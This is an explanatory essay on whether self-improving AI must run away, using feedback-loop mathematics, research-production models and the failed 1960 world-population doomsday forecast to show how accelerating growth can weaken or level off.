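# Why Self-Improving Systems Do Not Always Run Away: Negative Feedback and Limits to Growth

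## Self-reinforcing improvement and the claim that it runs away

A self-improving system is one whose results help to improve the system itself. Scientists build instruments that let them do more science. Companies spend part of their profits on cheaper ways to produce. AI models now write much of the code used to build their successors, and some researchers expect this loop to keep reinforcing itself until machines far surpass human intelligence, perhaps within a few years. Others expect it to speed progress up for a while and then weaken, as many other loops have done. Both camps accept that the loop exists, but they disagree about how much each round of improvement helps the next and what obstacles limit it.

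### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback occurs when a change in a quantity goes on to affect that same quantity. In positive feedback, an increase causes a further increase. In a savings account, for example, the bank adds interest to the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. In negative feedback, an increase sets off effects that slow or reverse it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a room that has grown too warm.

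Feedback is positive if a change reinforces itself, however weakly. A savings account that pays 0.1% a year has positive feedback, but its balance takes almost 700 years to double. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a firm that spends $10 million a year on making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. The firm can put these savings into more research, so the feedback is positive, but it is weak.

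A loop can also be fairly strong and still level off. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called k. If k is 0.5, one stray neutron leads on average to half a neutron, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of two counting the first. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. As Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, k rose, and after each pull the neutron level climbed and then settled at a new height. Once k passed 1, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

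Yudkowsky sorts predictions about AI in the same way. In a "fizzle", each round of improvement yields too little to sustain the next. In a "combustion", growth continues at about the pace of a healthy economy or somewhat faster. In an "explosion", AI reinvests its gains so quickly and profitably that it soon outpaces everything around it. He uses the reactor only as an illustration, because uranium, unlike an intelligent designer facing an obstacle, does not look for ways around a control rod.

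### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The expectation of an explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" follow an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

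Good's reasoning readily supports the step to one better machine. For an intelligence explosion, each improvement must also make the next one at least as easy, and Good took that for granted.

The philosopher David Chalmers later made the missing step explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). In his version of the argument, people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Because that machine is a better designer, it builds another that surpasses it by at least the same ratio, and the process repeats. Each step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and names several ways it could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be much better designers.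 Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the system that started the process.

The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If a hundredfold increase is enough for superintelligence, and each generation improves on the last by 10%, it only has to hold for 49 generations. Chalmers offers little support for the thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made an enormous difference to what each could design. Harris's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this example shows large returns at one moment in history, while the explosion needs them at every step. That seems right, even if there are only 49 steps. A definition of intelligence can't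 settle whether the returns would stay that large for so long, because that depends on how research works.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

When AI helps make better AI, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Yudkowsky popularised the phrase in the 2000s. It has since spread to company announcements and investor presentations, and its meaning has broadened.

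METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a note by two of its researchers on the confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use the term wherever models help to improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, for example, requires a closed loop in which each new model brings bigger improvements than the last, with no friction to reduce the gains. Lambert expects plenty of friction, so he predicts "lossy" self-improvement instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) requires full automation, meaning an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Even one person may use the term in different senses. *Definitions of Recursive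 Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which AI builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely become more and more productive.

If an engineer at Anthropic uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up the code that will train the next Claude, RSI is already under way in Karpathy's sense of the term. In Anthropic's sense it has not arrived, and in Lambert's it may never arrive. OpenAI admitted in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", which suggests that the company thinks of RSI as a matter of degree.

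People also shift from one meaning to another. Willison (2026) transcribed part of a video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026, before its stock-market flotation. In it the company predicts that Claude will find "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same chips, "entirely by itself", and that their number will therefore grow "faster and faster". The second claim does not follow from the first. Each multiplier could still be harder to find than the last in a laboratory with no human researchers, and a laboratory full of people could speed up from one year to the next because its tools kept improving.

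Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term for this reason and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. They cite estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that total staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. With inputs growing this quickly, rapid progress may reflect little more than rapid spending. Whether the loop could drive itself depends on what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing.

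Evidence can also bear on this claim. Almost every technology contributes in some way to its own improvement, so we learn little about how fast AI will improve from finding that it does too.

### Once round the AI loop

The loop begins when an AI company uses its models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. This research yields better algorithms, which economists measure by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model once took 100 units of computing power to train and a new method reduces that to 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The company can then use 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400. Research can also improve chips. The company uses the better algorithms and chips to build a more capable model, which then helps with further research.

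The second path is financial. Customers pay for the better model, investors put in more money, and the company buys more chips and data. This path is slower because it requires building factories and power stations, whereas a new algorithm can run on existing chips.

Something can slow the loop at every stage:

| Stage of the loop | What can hold it back |
|---|---|
| Models help researchers | Tasks that models do poorly, such as choosing what to study; the time people need to check results |
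| Research yields better algorithms | Easy discoveries come first; experiments need computing power, and some must wait for the results of others |
| Research yields better chips | Physical limits; the cost of new factories and the time it takes to build them |
| Algorithms, chips and data yield a better model | Too little computing power for training; too little good data; the length of a training run |
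| Sales pay for more computing power | Rivals who imitate and cut prices; scarce electricity and capital; public opposition to data centres; slow adoption in the wider economy |

Several of these entries describe a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits the result however plentiful everything else is. A thousand extra automated researchers would achieve little without chips to test their ideas on. A bottleneck matters less when something else can replace the scarce input, but nobody knows well how far this is possible in AI research. At Anthropic, human reviewers could not keep up as Claude produced more code, and review became the new bottleneck. The company has since added an automated reviewer to work alongside them, so bottlenecks can shift and may sometimes be eased. The METR researchers, who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine the likely shortages of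 data and computing power and do not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether it accelerates, how long it lasts and where it stops

Whether growth accelerates and how far it goes can have different answers, though arguments about runaway AI often treat them as one question. A quantity that grows by 10% a year never accelerates in percentage terms, yet after a century it is almost 14,000 times its original size. If it instead grows by 10% one year, 20% the next and 40% the year after, and then stops, its growth has accelerated sharply but it has not even doubled.

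Cunningham and colleagues think short bursts of this kind are likely in AI. Models will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than with others. Suppose that two necessary processes each use half the computing power of a training run, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI improves that process at an accelerating pace, making it a thousand or a million times more efficient, the other still needs as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency cannot quite double. The "growth spurt" then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too.

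Chalmers discusses an argument that Yudkowsky sketched in 1996 and later gave up. In this argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do that work on the chips they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed in the model is infinite. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics would stop the process before then, but he sees no reason to think that the human brain is anywhere near those limits. Physical limits therefore offer little reassurance, because growth could continue far beyond human ability before reaching them.

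A self-improvement loop that dies out can still cause large changes. In Fermi's pile, a chain reaction with k at 0.9 dies out, but one neutron still leads to ten in total, counting the first. Anthropic thinks AI progress is unlikely to stall, but expects major changes even if capabilities were to stay at their mid-2026 level. By then, one of its models, Mythos Preview, had found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within a few weeks, and fixing them fast enough had become the hard part.

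## When a feedback loop accelerates, and when it slows down

### Amplification

Suppose that an improvement worth one unit causes g further units in the next round, and that each of those causes g more. The total is 1 + g + g² + g³ + … If g is below 1, the terms shrink and the total approaches 1/(1 − g). In the example of Fermi's pile, g is 0.9, so the total is ten neutrons. If g is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and if g is above 1, every round adds more. In both cases the total grows without limit.

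Small differences in g matter a great deal when g is near 1. Raising g from 0.50 to 0.55 lifts the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts it from 10 to 20. A researcher who estimates g at 0.95, give or take 0.1, does not know whether the loop multiplies gains by about seven or makes them grow without limit.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies a similar test to AI research. Its "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small gain in research ability grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. In the basic model, a company that buys more chips and hires more people moves faster but doesn't change the number, because both quantities rise by the same factor. Conversely, a loop that has just passed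 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time.

### The feedback exponent

When improvements arrive in a steady stream, it is easier to treat growth as continuous. Let A be the level of a technology and dA/dt the speed at which it rises. A simple equation covers most of the possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the pace. The feedback exponent, p, measures how strongly the technology's current level, A, drives its further growth. If p is 0, the technology's level has no effect on its growth, and A rises by the same amount every year. Any p above 0 gives positive feedback. The percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1), so as A rises, it falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1 and increases if p is above 1.

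The table starts each case at A = 1 with k = 1.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at time 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| A at time 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| A at time 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | 41% longer | the same | 29% shorter |

When p is 0.5, A grows without limit, reaching 100 at time 18 and 10,000 at time 198. Only its percentage growth rate falls, from 100% per unit of time at the start to 10% when A is 100 and 1% when A is 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of growth "fizzling out", which describes the growth rate fairly but could wrongly suggest that progress stops.

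When p is 1.5, the first doubling takes about 0.59 units of time, the next 0.41 and the next 0.29. Infinitely many of these intervals add up to 2 units, just as the shrinking intervals in Yudkowsky's early sketch added up to four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The infinite value is a sign that some other force must take over, but the equation may still accurately describe a long stretch of growth before that happens.

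In this equation, even slight acceleration takes A to infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on using a power of A. If dA/dt equals A log A instead, the percentage growth rate rises for ever but A is finite at every date. A quantity that grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on remains finite too, though after a year it is about 310 times its original size. Reaching infinity at a finite date also requires the generation time, the time that one trip round the loop takes, to shrink towards zero.

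Whether growth accelerates can also depend on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate in Elo. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, and neither measure is obviously the right one.

Some measures can reach infinity without a dramatic change in the system. If a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, then never, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. A claim that AI progress is super-exponential therefore means little unless we know which quantity is being measured.

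### Research by people and research by AI

The exponent p describes a loop without explaining it. For research, economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number speeds progress up by only 41%, because some of them pursue the same ideas or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

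If the number of researchers stays constant, L^λ is also constant and the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 − β. When ideas get harder to find, β is above 0, so p is below 1 and percentage growth slows. The model can still produce steady exponential growth if the number of researchers keeps growing, which was Jones's explanation for the long rise of technology.

The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β. It stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses this relationship to interpret r as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is 0.5, for example, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. Ord uses r for a different quantity,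 the feedback exponent p.

Now let AI do all the research. If A measures how efficiently software uses computing power, then doubling A allows a company to run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Labour becomes L = CA, where C depends on the fixed stock of chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The feedback exponent has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contains the same derivation and researcher Tom Davidson's name for the result, a "software-only singularity".

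An automated workforce grows as fast as A does. If r is above 1, a workforce growing at any given rate makes A grow at a faster rate, which in turn speeds up the workforce's growth. If r is below 1, A grows at a slower rate than the workforce that drives it, so the loop slows down.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the example of a system that produces 20 units of output from 200 units of input and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1%. If doubling the inputs to 400 also doubles output, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and still grows by 1%. If doubling the inputs quadruples output, to 80, the system reinvests 8 units and grows by 2%. After another such doubling, to 800 units of input, it grows by 4%. Positive feedback alone does not produce acceleration, because a larger system needs more new input to maintain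 the same growth rate.

How quickly growth accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which are central values from limited data. With a gap of 0.39, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, software progress after about 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

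But a λ of 1.40 is hard to reconcile with duplicated effort, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1. Halving both values, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at about 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up then takes longer, about 32 months. So r alone does not determine how sudden the acceleration would be.

The step from L to CA also relies on a large unstated assumption that enough copies can substitute for a better researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and he models efficiency and capability separately. In his model, capability determines how many tasks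 AI has mastered, and efficiency determines how much work it can do on them.

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the company has more and more automated researchers waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips across them. The simple condition r > 1 applies once AI can do every research task about as well as people. Before then, it is too lenient because it ignores the tasks AI cannot yet do. Chan and colleagues note that it could also be too strict if a more capable system makes discoveries that no number of weaker ones could.

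### Combining several loops

Better algorithms change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. Cunningham and colleagues combine such effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. They multiply the elasticities along each loop, add the products, and compare the sum with 1.

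Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.9%. The loop through capability has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Suppose also that 1% better algorithms directly speed up further discovery by 0.4%. Either loop alone would be too weak to accelerate growth, but their combined strength is 1.12, which is above the threshold of 1, so growth accelerates. If AI then began to produce ideas faster than people could check them, and the effect of capability on research fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the combined strength would drop to 0.8 and growth would slow.

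Because the steps are multiplied together, one very weak step can disable a whole loop. The product also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure AI capability, which nobody agrees on. A different scale would change both 0.8 and 0.9, but the two changes would cancel out.

The research equation is a special case of this rule. Its direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and its loop through automated labour has a strength of λ, which add up to the exponent 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the test into a form that resembles the amplification series. In the invented example, 0.72 + 0.4 > 1 is equivalent to 0.72/(1 − 0.4) > 1. The direct loop is too weak to keep growth going on its own, but it multiplies the effect of the other loop by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. When several sectors improve one another's research, as in the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce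 Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the test has to cover the whole network.

### Growth towards a ceiling

None of these equations contains an upper limit. The simplest way to add one to exponential growth is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, and the bracket is the fraction of K still unused. If K is 1,000 and A is 10, the bracket equals 0.99, so the growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling. It is 10% lower when A is 100 and 50% lower when A is 500. A rises by the largest amount per unit of time at 500, which is the inflection point. After that, the curve flattens and approaches 1,000 without crossing it.

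The levels of the logistic and exponential curves also stay close together for a long time. If both start at 1 and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000, it stands at 9.9 when the exponential one reaches 10, and at 91 when the exponential one reaches 100. Measurements of AI capability are far too rough to detect the gap between 9.9 and 10. A ceiling of one million would look the same at that stage, so we cannot tell from early data whether a ceiling exists or how high it is.

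An attempt to find the ceiling in AI data shows how difficult this is. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In early 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so the fit implied that task length would never grow to much more than double its mid-2025 level.

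The curve from Ge and colleagues passed much closer to the data than METR's exponential, but the comparison was uneven. They fitted their curve to the task lengths, which gives most weight to the newest models, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of those lengths. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either shape, and presented their curve as a warning about fragile forecasts.

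The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released after the analysis departed from the curve. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues estimated the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. The plateau did not arrive when predicted, though one could still come.

Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation that does not depend on the date. They modelled AI capability as the product of two technologies, basic language models and the later training of those models to reason step by step, each with its own S-shaped curve. They proved that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, each technique has a limit, and progress continues as long as researchers find new techniques before the old ones reach their limits.

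Accelerating growth can also reach a ceiling. Ord thinks AI might grow exponentially at the pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortens each cycle of the loop, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. He lists several possible ceilings, including those set by silicon chips, neural networks, and a lack of training data for some skills. Many of these are well below the limits of intelligence itself, though perhaps still far above human ability.

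### Temporary acceleration

Growth can stop accelerating long before it reaches a ceiling, because the elasticities can change. In the earlier example of a training run, two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one of them. At first, making that process 1% more efficient makes the whole run 0.5% more efficient. Once the process is nine times as efficient as the other, a further 1% adds only 0.1% overall, and at 99 times it adds 0.01%. AI may still be as good at improving the process as ever, but the loop's strength is a product of elasticities, so it approaches zero as this one does.

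A low limit on how much a single component can improve has the same effect. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making trained models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

Burtsev reaches a similar result by modeling the difficulty of research. In his model, gains get harder as a research approach nears the limit of what it can deliver, and the difficulty eventually rises faster than any bounded feedback can match. With one plausible choice of numbers, his reproduction number starts at 2, falls to 1 halfway to the limit and keeps falling, so gains amplify until the halfway point and then fade. A new scientific idea could move the limit further away and start another period of amplification.

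A short spurt of accelerating growth can have a large effect even after it ends. Suppose that p in the equation starts at 1.5 and drops to 0.5 when A reaches 100, at time 1.8, with no sudden break in the speed of growth. The percentage growth rate falls from then on, but from such a high level that A reaches 3,600 one unit of time later. Plain exponential growth from the same starting value at time 0 would have taken A to about 16 by then. For anyone worried about the speed of AI progress, it therefore matters how fast growth has become by the time it stops accelerating.

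Observing a feedback loop for a limited time cannot settle how it will end. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, and one below 1 is some evidence that it will not, but the elasticity could change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes the same point about systems that have become better at improving themselves over a few generations. Ord suggests also tracking how the elasticity is changing and how much further developers can shorten each cycle.

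## Population growth: a runaway trend that stopped

World population is a well-documented case of a feedback loop that sped up for centuries and then weakened. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) puts population growth at 0.04% a year before 1700 and 2.3% at its peak in 1963. In 1960, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois extended the curve and calculated a date on which population would reach infinity.

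### Infinity on a Friday

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the logistic curve, which describes the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well. As these populations grow, their members compete for limited food, and growth per head falls. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. The paper therefore assumes that growth per head rises with population size.

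They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve of this kind that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. The population doubles each time half the remaining time passes, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The feedback exponent is about 2.

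The curve typically differed from the population estimates by only 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also extended the curve backwards, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

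The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was von Foerster's birthday. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and wanted to draw attention to the need for population control. He and his co-authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat that would hold the average family to just over two children.

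### More people, more ideas, more food

The engineers did not explain in any detail how a larger population would grow faster. The economist Kremer (1993) later did, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by combining two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that when people earn more than they need to sustain their numbers, the population grows until crowding on a fixed amount of land brings income back down. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the old standard of living. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, which everyone can then use.

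If land accounts for a third of output, doubling the population on the same land cuts output per head by about a fifth. Technology has to improve by only 26% to make up for this. For small changes, 1% better technology supports 3% more people. With A for technology, g for each person's research productivity and 1 − α for land's share of output, the model comes down to two equations:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

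(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

The second equation makes the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is almost exactly what the engineers had assumed.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Over that period, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The earliest figures rest on archaeology and are very rough, and a single world history cannot show that larger populations caused the faster growth. Kremer therefore also compared societies that had no contact with one another, which gives better evidence for the mechanism than the worldwide estimates do. The societies that began with more land, and so with more people, went on to develop technology faster.

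Researchers still dispute whether the long-run data follow one smooth curve or a series of jumps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimates that since 10,000 BCE the growth rate of world output has risen roughly with the square root of output, rather than in direct proportion to it. Such growth still accelerates to infinity, but less abruptly.

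Population growth in Kremer's model can also accelerate when ideas become much harder to find. If β in Jones's research equation is 1, a fixed number of inventors would improve technology by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. Population growth still accelerates, because 1% better technology brings 3% more inventors. With land's share at a third, it accelerates whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1/3.

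### How the forecast failed

For more than thirty years the forecast seemed to be coming true. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a list of follow-ups to the original article, includes a 1987 note in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. Yet *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the curve's growing divergence from the data to the late 1970s. Comparing the curve with Kremer's population figures shows how both accounts can be right.

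| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth over the previous decade, on the curve | Actual yearly growth over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

By the 1980s, population was growing much more slowly than the forecast required, but it was still above the curve because it had earlier grown faster than predicted. Someone who watched only the total would have noticed the slowdown more than a decade late. Once population fell below the curve, the gap widened quickly. World population reached 8 billion in 2022, when the curve stood at more than 40 billion. In July 2026, four months before the date when the forecast had population becoming infinite, dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026)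 reported a United Nations estimate of about 8.3 billion.

Yakovenko revisited the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the engineers' single curve had combined several phases of growth. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1700, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and until 2000 population followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population during this last phase. The fitted date of the singularity thus became 1,100 years earlier when the economy changed, which casts doubt on how accurately anyone could have predicted it in Elizabeth I's time.

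The break is clearest in a plot of 1 divided by the population against time. If growth is hyperbolic, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Yakovenko's points follow such a line fairly closely until 2000 and then bend above it.

Yakovenko fitted a new curve to the bend, and it implies that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and drop below 6 billion by 2062. The UN's estimate has already passed that peak. The World Bank figures he used run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in mid-2023 and, at the current pace, would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The curve fitted three centuries of data, but its forecast failed within about a year of publication.

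Actual growth since 2000 has been much less dramatic than either curve. The world added 69 million people in 2025, about as many as in a typical year of the 1960s, when the total population was less than half as large. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN expected in 2024 that population would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A newer estimate, reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026), puts the peak in 2056.

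### The link that broke

The trend ended because births fell, not because hunger or lack of space raised deaths. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, puts the global average at about 5 children per woman in 1950 and a little above 2 today. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, so population growth speeds up before it slows. This helps explain why population ran ahead of the forecast in the decades just before the forecast failed.

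Kremer's fuller model shows how the loop between population and technology could end its own runaway growth. Populations can only grow so fast, because people need years to grow up and have children. As ideas arrive more quickly, output begins to grow faster than population, and income per person rises. In poor societies, higher income speeds up population growth because more children survive. Above some level of income, however, families choose to have fewer children, so further technological progress slows population growth. The positive feedback thus sets off a negative feedback, and extra output raises incomes instead of supporting a larger population.

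Economists have several explanations for why richer families have fewer children. As wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income to spend time raising a child. Parents may also prefer educating two children well to raising five, and they may no longer depend on their children in old age. These explanations may not be enough. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who find that most of the fall in fertility has taken place outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. Rising income alone does not easily account for that. They suggest that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, while the blog's own comment points to the slow spread of birth control.

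The fall in births, whatever caused it, explains the slowdown in population growth much better than the physical explanation Yakovenko prefers, that population cannot keep changing on timescales shorter than a human life. Such a limit is a good reason to rule out an infinite population, but it would leave population growing at a constant, rapid percentage rate. The actual rate has fallen by more than half since 1963.

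Once higher output no longer led to more people, economic growth stopped accelerating, but the rest of the feedback loop kept working and progress continued. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years.

### What the case implies for AI

A good fit to past data does not establish a future singularity. The population data did not even settle the date. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years, and Yakovenko reports that 2030, 2040 and 2050 all gave decent fits to the data up to 2000. The equations can also break down near the singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the engineers' hyperbola as an approximation that holds only while the population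 is small.

This lesson has limits, because the acceleration was real. Someone who dismissed the curve in 1960 because population cannot become infinite would have been surprised when it grew from 3 billion to more than 5 billion over the next thirty years. Studying the mechanism would have given a better forecast. Demographers expected the slowdown because they had seen individual countries go through the demographic transition. AI has few such precedents, so a forecaster has to examine each link of the feedback loop separately.

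Scott Alexander draws the opposite lesson in the essay *1960*, which builds on ideas from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If growth stopped accelerating because more wealth no longer led to more people, then AI could restore the feedback loop. A richer society would buy more computing power, run more automated researchers on it, get more ideas and become richer still. Davidson makes a similar argument in economic terms. For most of history labour was "accumulable", meaning that more output led to more workers. The demographic transition ended that, and AI that could replace human workers would make labour accumulable again.

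The argument is right that the brake on human population growth would not apply to AI. Raising children takes parents' time, and they give up more income for it as their wages rise. A child also takes about twenty years to become a researcher. A company can copy a trained model almost at once, and as it grows richer it can afford more copies. But families could also have afforded more children as they grew richer, and they chose to spend their money on other things. Companies and governments could likewise choose to spend the gains from AI on other things, although their rapidly growing spending on computing power shows no sign of this so far.

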